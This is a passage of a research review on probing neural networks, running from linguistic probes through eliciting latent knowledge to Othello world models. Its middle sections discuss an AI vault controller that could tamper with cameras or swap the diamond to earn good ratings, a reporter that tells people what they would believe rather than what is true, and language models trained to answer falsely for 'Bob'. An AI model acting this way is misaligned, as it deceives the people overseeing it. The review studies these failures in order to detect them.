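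Barez and colleagues go a little too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. High selectivity is evidence against memorization, but a probe meant to detect tense could also be highly selective if it actually distinguished newspapers from instruction manuals. The identity assumption therefore needs a different check.

### How strong a probe should be

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that a representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called this a false dichotomy and argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex.

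Their argument starts from a definition. Let T be a word's tag and R its activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the activation, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The *mutual information* between them,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

is how much the activation reveals about the tag. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly. But a probe's average loss on new sentences, the quantity that it minimizes in training, equals H(T | R) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

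I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss.

A better probe has a smaller penalty and so gives a closer estimate. For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

To judge that figure, Pimentel and colleagues used a *control function*, which removes some information from the activation before it reaches the probe. Theirs replaced each BERT activation with a fixed vector for the word, the same in every sentence. The loss rose only to 0.39, so the context in BERT's activations contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat the fixed vectors on parts of speech in five of eleven languages. On labeling the grammatical relation between two words, the largest gain was 12%, in English. The estimated gain on parts of speech in Turkish was negative, at −0.13 bits. In theory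 the gain can't be negative, because a BERT activation already identifies the word. The Turkish result shows that even strong probes trained on limited data can miss the true value by as much as the effect they are meant to measure.

Pimentel and colleagues then proved that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different activation, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. Alain and Bengio's hex dump, which contains everything in the photograph of the lion, illustrated the same idea. A perfect probe would give the same result for any network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not, so it would measure a fact about English instead of the network. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers really care about how easily a probe can extract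 the information, and that this ease needed a proper definition.

A few weeks earlier, Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had proposed a definition. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a tag it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to get it to him must also be counted.

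In one version, Alice sends the tags in blocks, the first without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retraining on everything sent so far before each new block. In an invented example with eight yes/no labels, the first two take 1 bit each. If the probe then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the next two and 0.95 on the last four, those labels take 0.32 and 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits instead of 8. Random tags for each word take far more bits, since the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has seen that word. The total, called the *description length*, is therefore shorter when the probe learns quickly and predicts accurately.

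A second version directly includes the code length of the probe's weights in its measure, and its results agreed with those of the first. The table shows this version's results for a large multilayer probe on ELMo, using the same real and random part-of-speech tags as Hewitt and Liang.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
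|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbits | 267 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbits | 470 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbits | 612 kbits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer code for them. Training trimmed unneeded units from a probe that began with two hidden layers of 1,000, leaving 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was always shorter for the real tags. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed when they trained the same probe from a different random start.

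The two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest. The strongest probe gives the best answer to whether information is in an activation at all, though Pimentel and colleagues' proof makes that answer predictable for anything the text determines. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network has arranged the information so that it is easy to use, because that also depends on how much effort it takes to read. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argued that researchers can game either accuracy or simplicity by optimizing it alone, and that they should weigh the two together. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations amount to the same control, which removed much of the difference between control tasks and control functions.

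In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions, if two language models always produce the same output, their final activations can differ only by a change of coordinates, which stretches, rotates or shifts the whole space. A sensible family of probes should not find a property in one model and miss it in the other merely because the coordinates differ. The only families that meet this condition and have a limited number of adjustable weights are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activation values, as in the squared distances of the structural probe.

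A degree-2 probe can sort the four activations in the earlier example, which no straight line could. The product of the two numbers is 1 for the past-tense verbs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for the present-tense verbs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across models of several sizes. Their theory is a better justification for linear probes than habit, but it doesn't show which degree to stop at, and the proof about coordinates covers only the final layer.

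### Sentences made of invented words

A probe can be simple and selective, have a short description, and still detect the wrong thing. In ordinary sentences, the meanings of the words often reveal the grammar. Anyone who sees "dog", "chased" and "ball" can guess that "dog" is the subject without knowing any syntax, and a syntax probe might rely on the same clues. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences that have grammar but no meaning, like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where a reader can tell that "slithy" is an adjective and "toves" a plural noun.

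They added regular endings such as plurals to a list of English-looking nonsense words, which gave them 1,361 words. They then replaced real words in about 1,400 parsed test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical type, which kept each sentence's structure and correct tree the same. They trained two syntax probes on normal sentences and scored them on the original and altered test sentences. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The other, the *perceptron probe*, also works with distances between words but learns directly to produce the right tree.

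All the probes did worse on the invented words. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. BERT still outperformed the best baseline, which combined fixed word vectors with word positions, by 20.4 points.

The structural probe lost more of its advantage. Its score was the correlation between predicted and true distances, and the baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

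The simple baselines do well because the task has few possible answers. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if links have no direction or label, and some are much more common than others. With directions and labels, it has more than a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell wrote that existing work had not "rigorously tested whether BERT encodes syntax", but they did not conclude that it doesn't. The probes had been trained on normal sentences, so the drop might reflect that training rather than BERT's limits. A fair test would have trained them on invented words too, but there weren't enough of those. BERT itself may also handle words it has never seen badly. Even so, a probe that detected only syntax, in a model that represents syntax cleanly, should not have lost this much. At least part of what earlier researchers had labeled "syntax" was something correlated with it.

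### Information the task never needed

The checks so far concern what the probe reads, but Ravichander and colleagues asked whether the network needs that information. As described earlier, a probe could decode tense even from networks trained only on past-tense sentences. They called training data that holds one property constant a *control dataset*.

The result also held for the number of the subject and of the direct object. A probe told singular from plural subjects with 78.8% accuracy on networks trained only on sentences with singular subjects, and 79.5% on networks trained on the same number of sentences with both kinds. For direct objects, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%. Chance was 50% in each case. The probe can't have memorized the words that carried the property, because those in its training sentences did not reappear in its test sentences. Even when the researchers started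 from random word vectors, a probe could still decode subject number with about 69% accuracy, whether or not the networks were trained on the control dataset.

Ravichander and colleagues then built a fully controlled task. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when the network had fewer units, which suggests that a large network keeps traces of its input because it has room for them. Larger probes didn't necessarily do better.

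Unlike these small networks, a modern language model has the task of predicting almost any text, so few properties of language are wholly useless to it. The researchers also pointed out that a negative result may be more informative than a positive one. If a network does its task just as well after someone suppresses a property, it didn't need that property.

### Correcting activations and erasing them

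Two groups had tried to test whether networks use the information that probes find by intervening on the networks' internal states, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. In "The labels on the bottle are faded", the verb has to agree with "labels" even though "bottle" is nearer. They trained probes to predict the subject's number from the network's internal states, then used the probes to find where the network lost this information in sentences where it got the agreement wrong.

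Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probe to change the network's activations. A probe's *gradient* shows how changing each number in an activation would alter the probe's prediction. They used the gradient to adjust the activations while the network processed difficult sentences, and the network's accuracy on agreement rose considerably. They took this as evidence that probes can find features the network uses.

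*Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, removed information instead of correcting it. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation, with the erasure formula given earlier.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, project its direction out too, and repeat.
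4. Pass the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

The erasure has to be repeated because one probe rarely finds every direction that encodes a property. Suppose past-tense verbs have activations near (2, 1) and present-tense verbs near (−2, −1), and the first probe uses only the first number. Erasing its direction leaves activations near (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second probe can still separate perfectly.

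Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt word prediction, and that some easily decoded properties mattered little. They concluded that a high probing score does not mean that the model uses the information. They also used the removal method to reassess the evidence for a pipeline in BERT.

The two experiments tested different things, though Belinkov presents their conclusions as contrary. Giulianelli and colleagues showed that a network that has lost a subject's grammatical number can use that information once it is restored. Elazar and colleagues measured how much a network depends on a property in ordinary word prediction. A network could use restored information yet depend little on it in ordinary prediction, and Giulianelli and colleagues' changes had only a small effect on their model's predictions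 in general text. The networks and properties also differed. Together, the results suggest that probes sometimes find information that matters, but that a probe's score doesn't show when they have.

Repeating the erasure doesn't resolve the ambiguities described earlier. A linear method removes only what linear probes can find, so the property might survive in another form.

### What Belinkov's review allowed researchers to conclude

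Belinkov reviewed these criticisms in 2021 and concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, because a score such as 87.8, his example, means little without a comparison. Researchers need a lower bound, such as an untrained network or a guess at the most common label, and an upper bound, such as human performance or a system built for the task. With good controls and measures, they can make relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Claims about what a model uses require an intervention, but Belinkov observed that early work had "largely taken for granted" that a model uses what a probe finds.

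Not every study needed every check. A researcher who cares about how easily a property can be extracted should measure the probe's complexity, and one who cares about whether the model uses the property should intervene on the model's representations. Belinkov cites some evidence that ease of extraction and use are related. In Lovering and colleagues (2021), models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when its description length showed that it was easy to extract. That gives a weak reason to expect models to use easily readable information, though Elazar and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it.

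Two problems remained that no control removes. A probe can find only a property that someone thought to label, so researchers may overlook anything the network does that nobody has named. A dataset also represents a property imperfectly. Belinkov found few cases in which probing had led to a better model.

Tests with untrained networks and random labels showed that a large part of a probe's score may not support the presence assumption, and description length made the linearity assumption a matter of degree. Sentences with invented words cast doubt on the identity assumption for syntax. Control datasets and amnesic probing showed that accurate decoding does not establish that a model uses the information. None of these checks addressed ownership, and only the sentences with invented words really tested transfer.

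## Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 to 2023

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making future AI systems safe, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report asked how people could get a model to tell them facts that it knows and they cannot check. The ownership and transfer assumptions, which language researchers had barely tested, are central to this problem.

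### The diamond vault

In the main example, an AI system runs a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so the system plans for them. Its core is a *predictor*, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge some of the predicted videos, and a separate model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

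People judge the actions by the video alone, so a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture looks as good to them as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable system could find ways around them.

They proposed getting the answer from the predictor's internal state instead. They reasoned that the predictor must compute what will happen in the room before it can predict the video, so its internal state should contain the answer. They would add a second output head to the network, the *reporter*, which would read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

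A reporter is similar in form to a probe. In the report's pseudocode, it computes an answer from a question and the predictor's internal state, using its own weights, which are trained to fit human judgments. Unlike a linear probe, it can answer many questions and isn't limited to a weighted sum. The more important difference is that a linguist probing for tense can label any sentence, but nobody can reliably label the videos that matter most here, in which tampering leaves no visible trace.

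### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones honestly. People could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that they understand everything that happens, including any clumsy tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues thought honest answers might well carry over to harder cases, because the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

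They then described two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's internal state and expresses them in human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The invented cases below show where the two differ.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
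|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a burglar carries the diamond out | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: a burglar tapes a photograph over the lens | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No |
| Later: the system replaces the video feed and removes the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter according to its answers, so it does not favor either of these reporters over the other. Mistakes in the labels, however, would favor the human simulator. If a labeler overlooks the photograph in the third case and writes "yes", a good enough simulation of that labeler also answers "yes", and training penalizes the direct translator for correctly answering "no".

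The human simulator violates the ownership assumption because its answers reflect a person's view, not the predictor's. It also violates the transfer assumption because it is accurate only where people are. It is harder to catch than the tense probe that had learned to recognize newspapers instead of tense. A researcher could test that probe on past-tense instruction manuals, but the labels for testing the human simulator would come from people, whose beliefs its answers match.

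### What the predictor "knows"

Christiano and colleagues inferred what the predictor knew from the accuracy of its predictions. They argued that it could not have predicted what the camera would show, once the picture no longer matched the room, unless it "knew" that someone had tampered with the camera. They wrote that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge, and they considered only cases in which they thought it was clear whether the predictor knew something. Their informal criteria include that some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the network predicts better because of it. These are roughly the presence and use assumptions.

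A predictor that can accurately foresee the results of elaborate plans plausibly knows whether the diamond is still in the vault, but this inference can fail. If a predictor has often seen the picture freeze after a certain command, it could learn that rule and predict the frozen picture perfectly without tracking the diamond. A reporter would then have no knowledge of the diamond to extract. Ravichander and colleagues had shown that a network can carry information its task doesn't require. The vault argument depends on the reverse claim, that a network can't do its task without the information people expect it to use.

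To make the counterexample precise, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. They supposed that people do too, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator would look through all the points, find the diamond and report which of the person's values applies. The human simulator would ignore these variables and reason about the predicted video as the person would.

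They used the Bayes net as a test case and expected any trained model to be much messier. Their method was a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for any plausible case in which it fails. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that this method may miss strategies that exploit structure found in real networks. So the counterexample shows that the easy-to-hard strategy is not guaranteed to work, but it gives little evidence of how often the strategy would fail in practice.

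### Trying to rule out the human simulator

The first remedy considered in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was better training data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label what really happened. If the operator exploited one of a hundred software flaws, an observer might check three others and conclude that nothing was wrong, so a reporter that imitated the observer would be penalized. But a reporter that imitated a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

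The other remedies add a penalty to the training objective to raise the human simulator's loss.

- **Penalize complexity.** The human simulator needs a full account of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to know how each human concept corresponds to the predictor's variables. But the cost of translation grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, and the cost of simulating a person doesn't. With a big enough predictor, the simulator is simpler.
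- **Penalize reading late results.** The predicted video is the last thing the predictor computes, so a reporter that needs it looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues compared this penalty to attaching a question-answering head at every layer and preferring heads at earlier ones. But imagine a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, though not whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as either question is settled gives the wrong answer early.
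- **Penalize inconsistency across cases.** Suppose that after a harmless-looking action, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. The diamond then looks safe in about half the cases. A person who doesn't see why the action matters considers the two explanations equally likely, so the human simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases, a successful defense in 25%, and hardly ever both. If the two events were independent, both would occur in about 6% of cases. This suspicious pattern comes from reasoning backwards from the video, and a direct translator would not produce it. But a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

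In linguistic probing, Hewitt and Liang trusted simple probes more than complex ones. But in the worst case for eliciting latent knowledge, the simplest reporter is the human simulator, so a complexity penalty favors the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues did not find a solution, but were hopeful. Christiano put the chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC gave prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples published so far, then described new counterexamples to each of the main families of proposals.

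One prize-winning proposal, from Sam Marks, was to require that the reporter's answers change gradually. For example, in a series of thefts, a robber might raise a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second the first time, half a second the next and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames of the camera. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers throughout, while the human simulator answers "stolen" until the screen goes up too fast to see, then suddenly switches to "safe". ARC replied that a predictor's internal state might not change gradually either. If the predictor stored its picture of the world as a list of sentences, inserting one "not" would barely change the list but would greatly change the world it described.

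### Probing is missing from the report

The report doesn't mention probes or any research on linguistic probing. Its appendix on related work mostly discusses earlier ideas from AI safety, such as *ontology identification*, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's. The topic it covers that is closest to probing is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out how networks compute their outputs, for which it cites research on the circuits inside image-recognition networks.

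Christiano and colleagues imagined a simple case in which a single neuron represents the model's "beliefs" about the diamond and people just read that neuron. They expected the hard cases to be those in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. A reporter could then "make up" the structure that people were looking for. Random labels had already exposed this problem in large linguistic probes, though Christiano and colleagues seem to have reached it independently. They concluded that interpretability and training a reporter involve nearly the same problem of choosing among many possible readings of one network.

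Later readers connected eliciting latent knowledge to probing. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem as recovering the beliefs of models and builds on contrast-consistent search, a way to look for truth in activations without labels. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also ran the experiment described next. They called the classifier that reads a model's knowledge a "probe" and cited Alain and Bengio, who probed image networks. Their paper doesn't cite the syntax probes or the control tasks, so linguistic probing contributed at most indirectly.

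### Models that answer falsely for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made the problem measurable by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and systematically wrongly when the name was "Bob". They trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 models in all. The errors followed rules that someone might plausibly use. On addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in the "Bob" prompts if its first digit was one too high.

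The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could succeed by tracking either one. This resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the unwanted probe predicts what the model will say instead of what a person will believe. On Bob's prompts the true answer and the model's answer differ, so the probe's output there shows which one it learned to track.

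They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

All three scores measure agreement with the truth. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. It used logistic regression on the activations from both halves of *contrast pairs*, which are two copies of a question that end in opposite answers.

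The harder test was also closer to the 2021 problem. The researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. The best method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap between them. The table shows some of the tasks included in these averages.

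| Question | Bob's rule | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Is the review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a word like "not" | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% |
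| Is the city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% |

The models had trouble learning Bob's rule about capitals, so the floor and the ceiling are nearly equal, and a probe just 0.04 below the floor scores about −100%. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that the probe was useless. The results of 40% on a set of science questions and 49% on subtraction are harder to dismiss.

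Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on questions like those in training. If the best layer's AUROC was 0.90, they took the first layer that reached 0.88. This is similar to the 2021 idea of preferring a reporter that reads early results. It worked here, though nothing prevents a model from computing "what Bob would say" early.

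The correct answers were still easy to decode from the models' activations when the models answered as Bob. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.86 at the final layer, almost the same as on Alice's. The direction of a *difference-in-means* probe is the average activation for true examples minus the average for false ones. Interventions showed that these directions affected the models' output much more than the directions from logistic regression. Yet difference-in-means probes recovered 72% of the gap on contrast pairs, slightly less than logistic regression's 75%, so a probe can be better at detecting the truth while having less to do with how the model produces its answer.

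For each question, the researchers also collected the probes' outputs at every layer and measured how far the pattern of these outputs was from the patterns for Alice's easy questions. With the best probes, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. An alarm based on this distance could warn people not to trust an answer, even though it would not tell them the right one.

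These results are good evidence that the easy-to-hard strategy can work in real language models. They don't resolve the 2021 counterexample, because the experiments included no situation in which people were wrong and a probe could have learned to simulate them. The researchers knew all the answers, and the hard questions were hard only by measures such as the size of a number. The models had also learned facts and arithmetic before being trained to answer falsely, and the relatively light retraining may have left that knowledge in place. When the researchers let training change all the weights, the share recovered fell from 76% to 69% on the models where they compared the two methods. A model that developed its own reasons to mislead people might store the truth differently, and the lie detectors in the first section that failed simple tests are a reason for caution.

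The word "untruthful" also doesn't quite fit some of the prompts. In four of the twelve sets, the question took the form "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern Hemisphere?" If Bob goes by longitude, the answer that is wrong about the city correctly reports his opinion. A probe that still finds the true answer on these prompts is detecting something other than Bob's opinion, which is modest evidence for the ownership assumption. It doesn't show that the model itself believes that answer, since a model could store a fact without holding any view of its own.

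### ARC's work by 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda, but by 2026 its researchers were working on a more basic problem, how to predict a network's behavior by analyzing its internals instead of running it many times. Trying random inputs and counting how often a network does something fails when the behavior is rare. If a model does something disastrous once in a million cases, a thousand trials will probably miss it. *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 ARC made outperforming this kind of sampling its main goal.

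This applies to the vault because an explanation of why a model's answers are accurate in training should indicate when they will stop being accurate. An appendix to the 2021 report contains a vague version of this idea. Both reporters could give consistent answers, but for different reasons, and a method that identified the reasons might distinguish them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) sets out a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. A tool that checks whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" is now optional in that plan.

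So far the results concern much simpler systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that is more efficient than sampling on basic, untrained networks with random weights. This is still far from finding out what a trained model knows.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he explains that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network to do it, and he gives this less than even odds. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

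Christiano and colleagues assumed that the knowledge was present in the model and argued, without an experiment, that a probe could fail to report the model's own beliefs and fail to transfer to harder questions at the same time. Mallen and colleagues tested transfer on 96 models. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the best linear probe recovered three quarters of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. This also supports the view that models represent facts linearly, at least for the kinds of facts they used. Their evidence that the probe read the model's own beliefs was weaker, because the false answers followed a rule they had taught the model, not the beliefs of a person who had been fooled.

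## The Othello network and the claim that concepts are directions

The vault argument relied on the assumption that a network can't predict well without tracking what is really happening. Nobody can check this in an imaginary vault, but anyone can compute the true state of a board game after each move. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network that only learns to continue sequences also tracks the state of the world that produces them.

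### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

Li and colleagues wrote each game as a sequence of up to 60 tokens, each naming the square where a player moved. They trained a transformer called Othello-GPT, with 8 layers and 512 numbers in each activation, to predict the next move. They started from random weights, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29%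 for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because when they trained a network without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error each probe reached at any layer of the network. The nonlinear probe has multiple layers.

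| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network didn't come from the probe computing the board on its own. The linear probe, however, was only about six points more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

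Li and colleagues took their method from earlier probing work, citing Alain and Bengio, Tenney and colleagues, and Hewitt and Manning, and followed Belinkov's advice to intervene. Each test case consisted of an unfinished game, one square and a new state for that square. They ran the network to its fourth layer and used the probe's gradient to adjust the activation until it encoded the changed board. They repeated the edit at every later layer because each one also draws on information from before the edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed.

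The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another thousand cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have found the right moves for those boards by recalling similar boards from training.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reanalyzed the random-game network with a linear probe, labeling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black and white. A nonlinear probe for color reached 98.7%.

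To see why the labels mattered so much, suppose an activation contains one number for the turn (1 for Black, −1 for White) and one for a disc's owner (1 for mine, −1 for yours). The disc's color is the product of the two.

| Turn | Owner | (turn, owner) | Product | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | (1, 1) | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | (1, −1) | −1 | white |
| White | mine | (−1, 1) | −1 | white |
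| White | yours | (−1, −1) | 1 | black |

These are the same four points that no straight line could sort in the tense example. A linear probe can read the owner from the second number alone, but it can't read the color. A nonlinear probe can read the color by multiplying the two numbers.

A linear probe for color can detect empty squares, because whether a square is empty depends only on which moves the players have made. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that always distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but guessed every color would be correct on about 53% + 47%/2 = 76% of squares. The two papers' linear color probes reached about 75% and 80%, so nearly all their errors were about color.

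Encoding discs as "mine" or "yours" makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. But a researcher who looked at the board saw two colors, which Nanda and colleagues described as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also noted that a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance nonlinearly but would linearly represent squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. Whether a representation is linear thus depends on the labels as well as the network. The same issue arises with Hewitt and Manning's squared tree distances. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

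The new probe also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations instead of following a gradient. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

The board representation didn't explain everything the network did. From about move 30, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the network's late-game predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network probably had more than one way to find legal moves.

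In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labels, and found that the models had learned similar features.

### Where the idea of directions came from

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Nanda and colleagues traced it to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), who worked with word embeddings before probing became common. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Nobody trained a classifier to find this pattern. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" served as a direction for gender.

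Vision researchers reached a similar idea separately. In the essay "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues studied an image-recognition network in which detectors for lines combine into detectors for curves. They proposed that a network's basic units are *features*, which correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often treated the language and vision work as separate, and that mechanistic interpretability later brought them together.

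If each concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 512 numbers could hold only 512 concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and others, demonstrated *superposition* in small networks, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The activation is then a sum,

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

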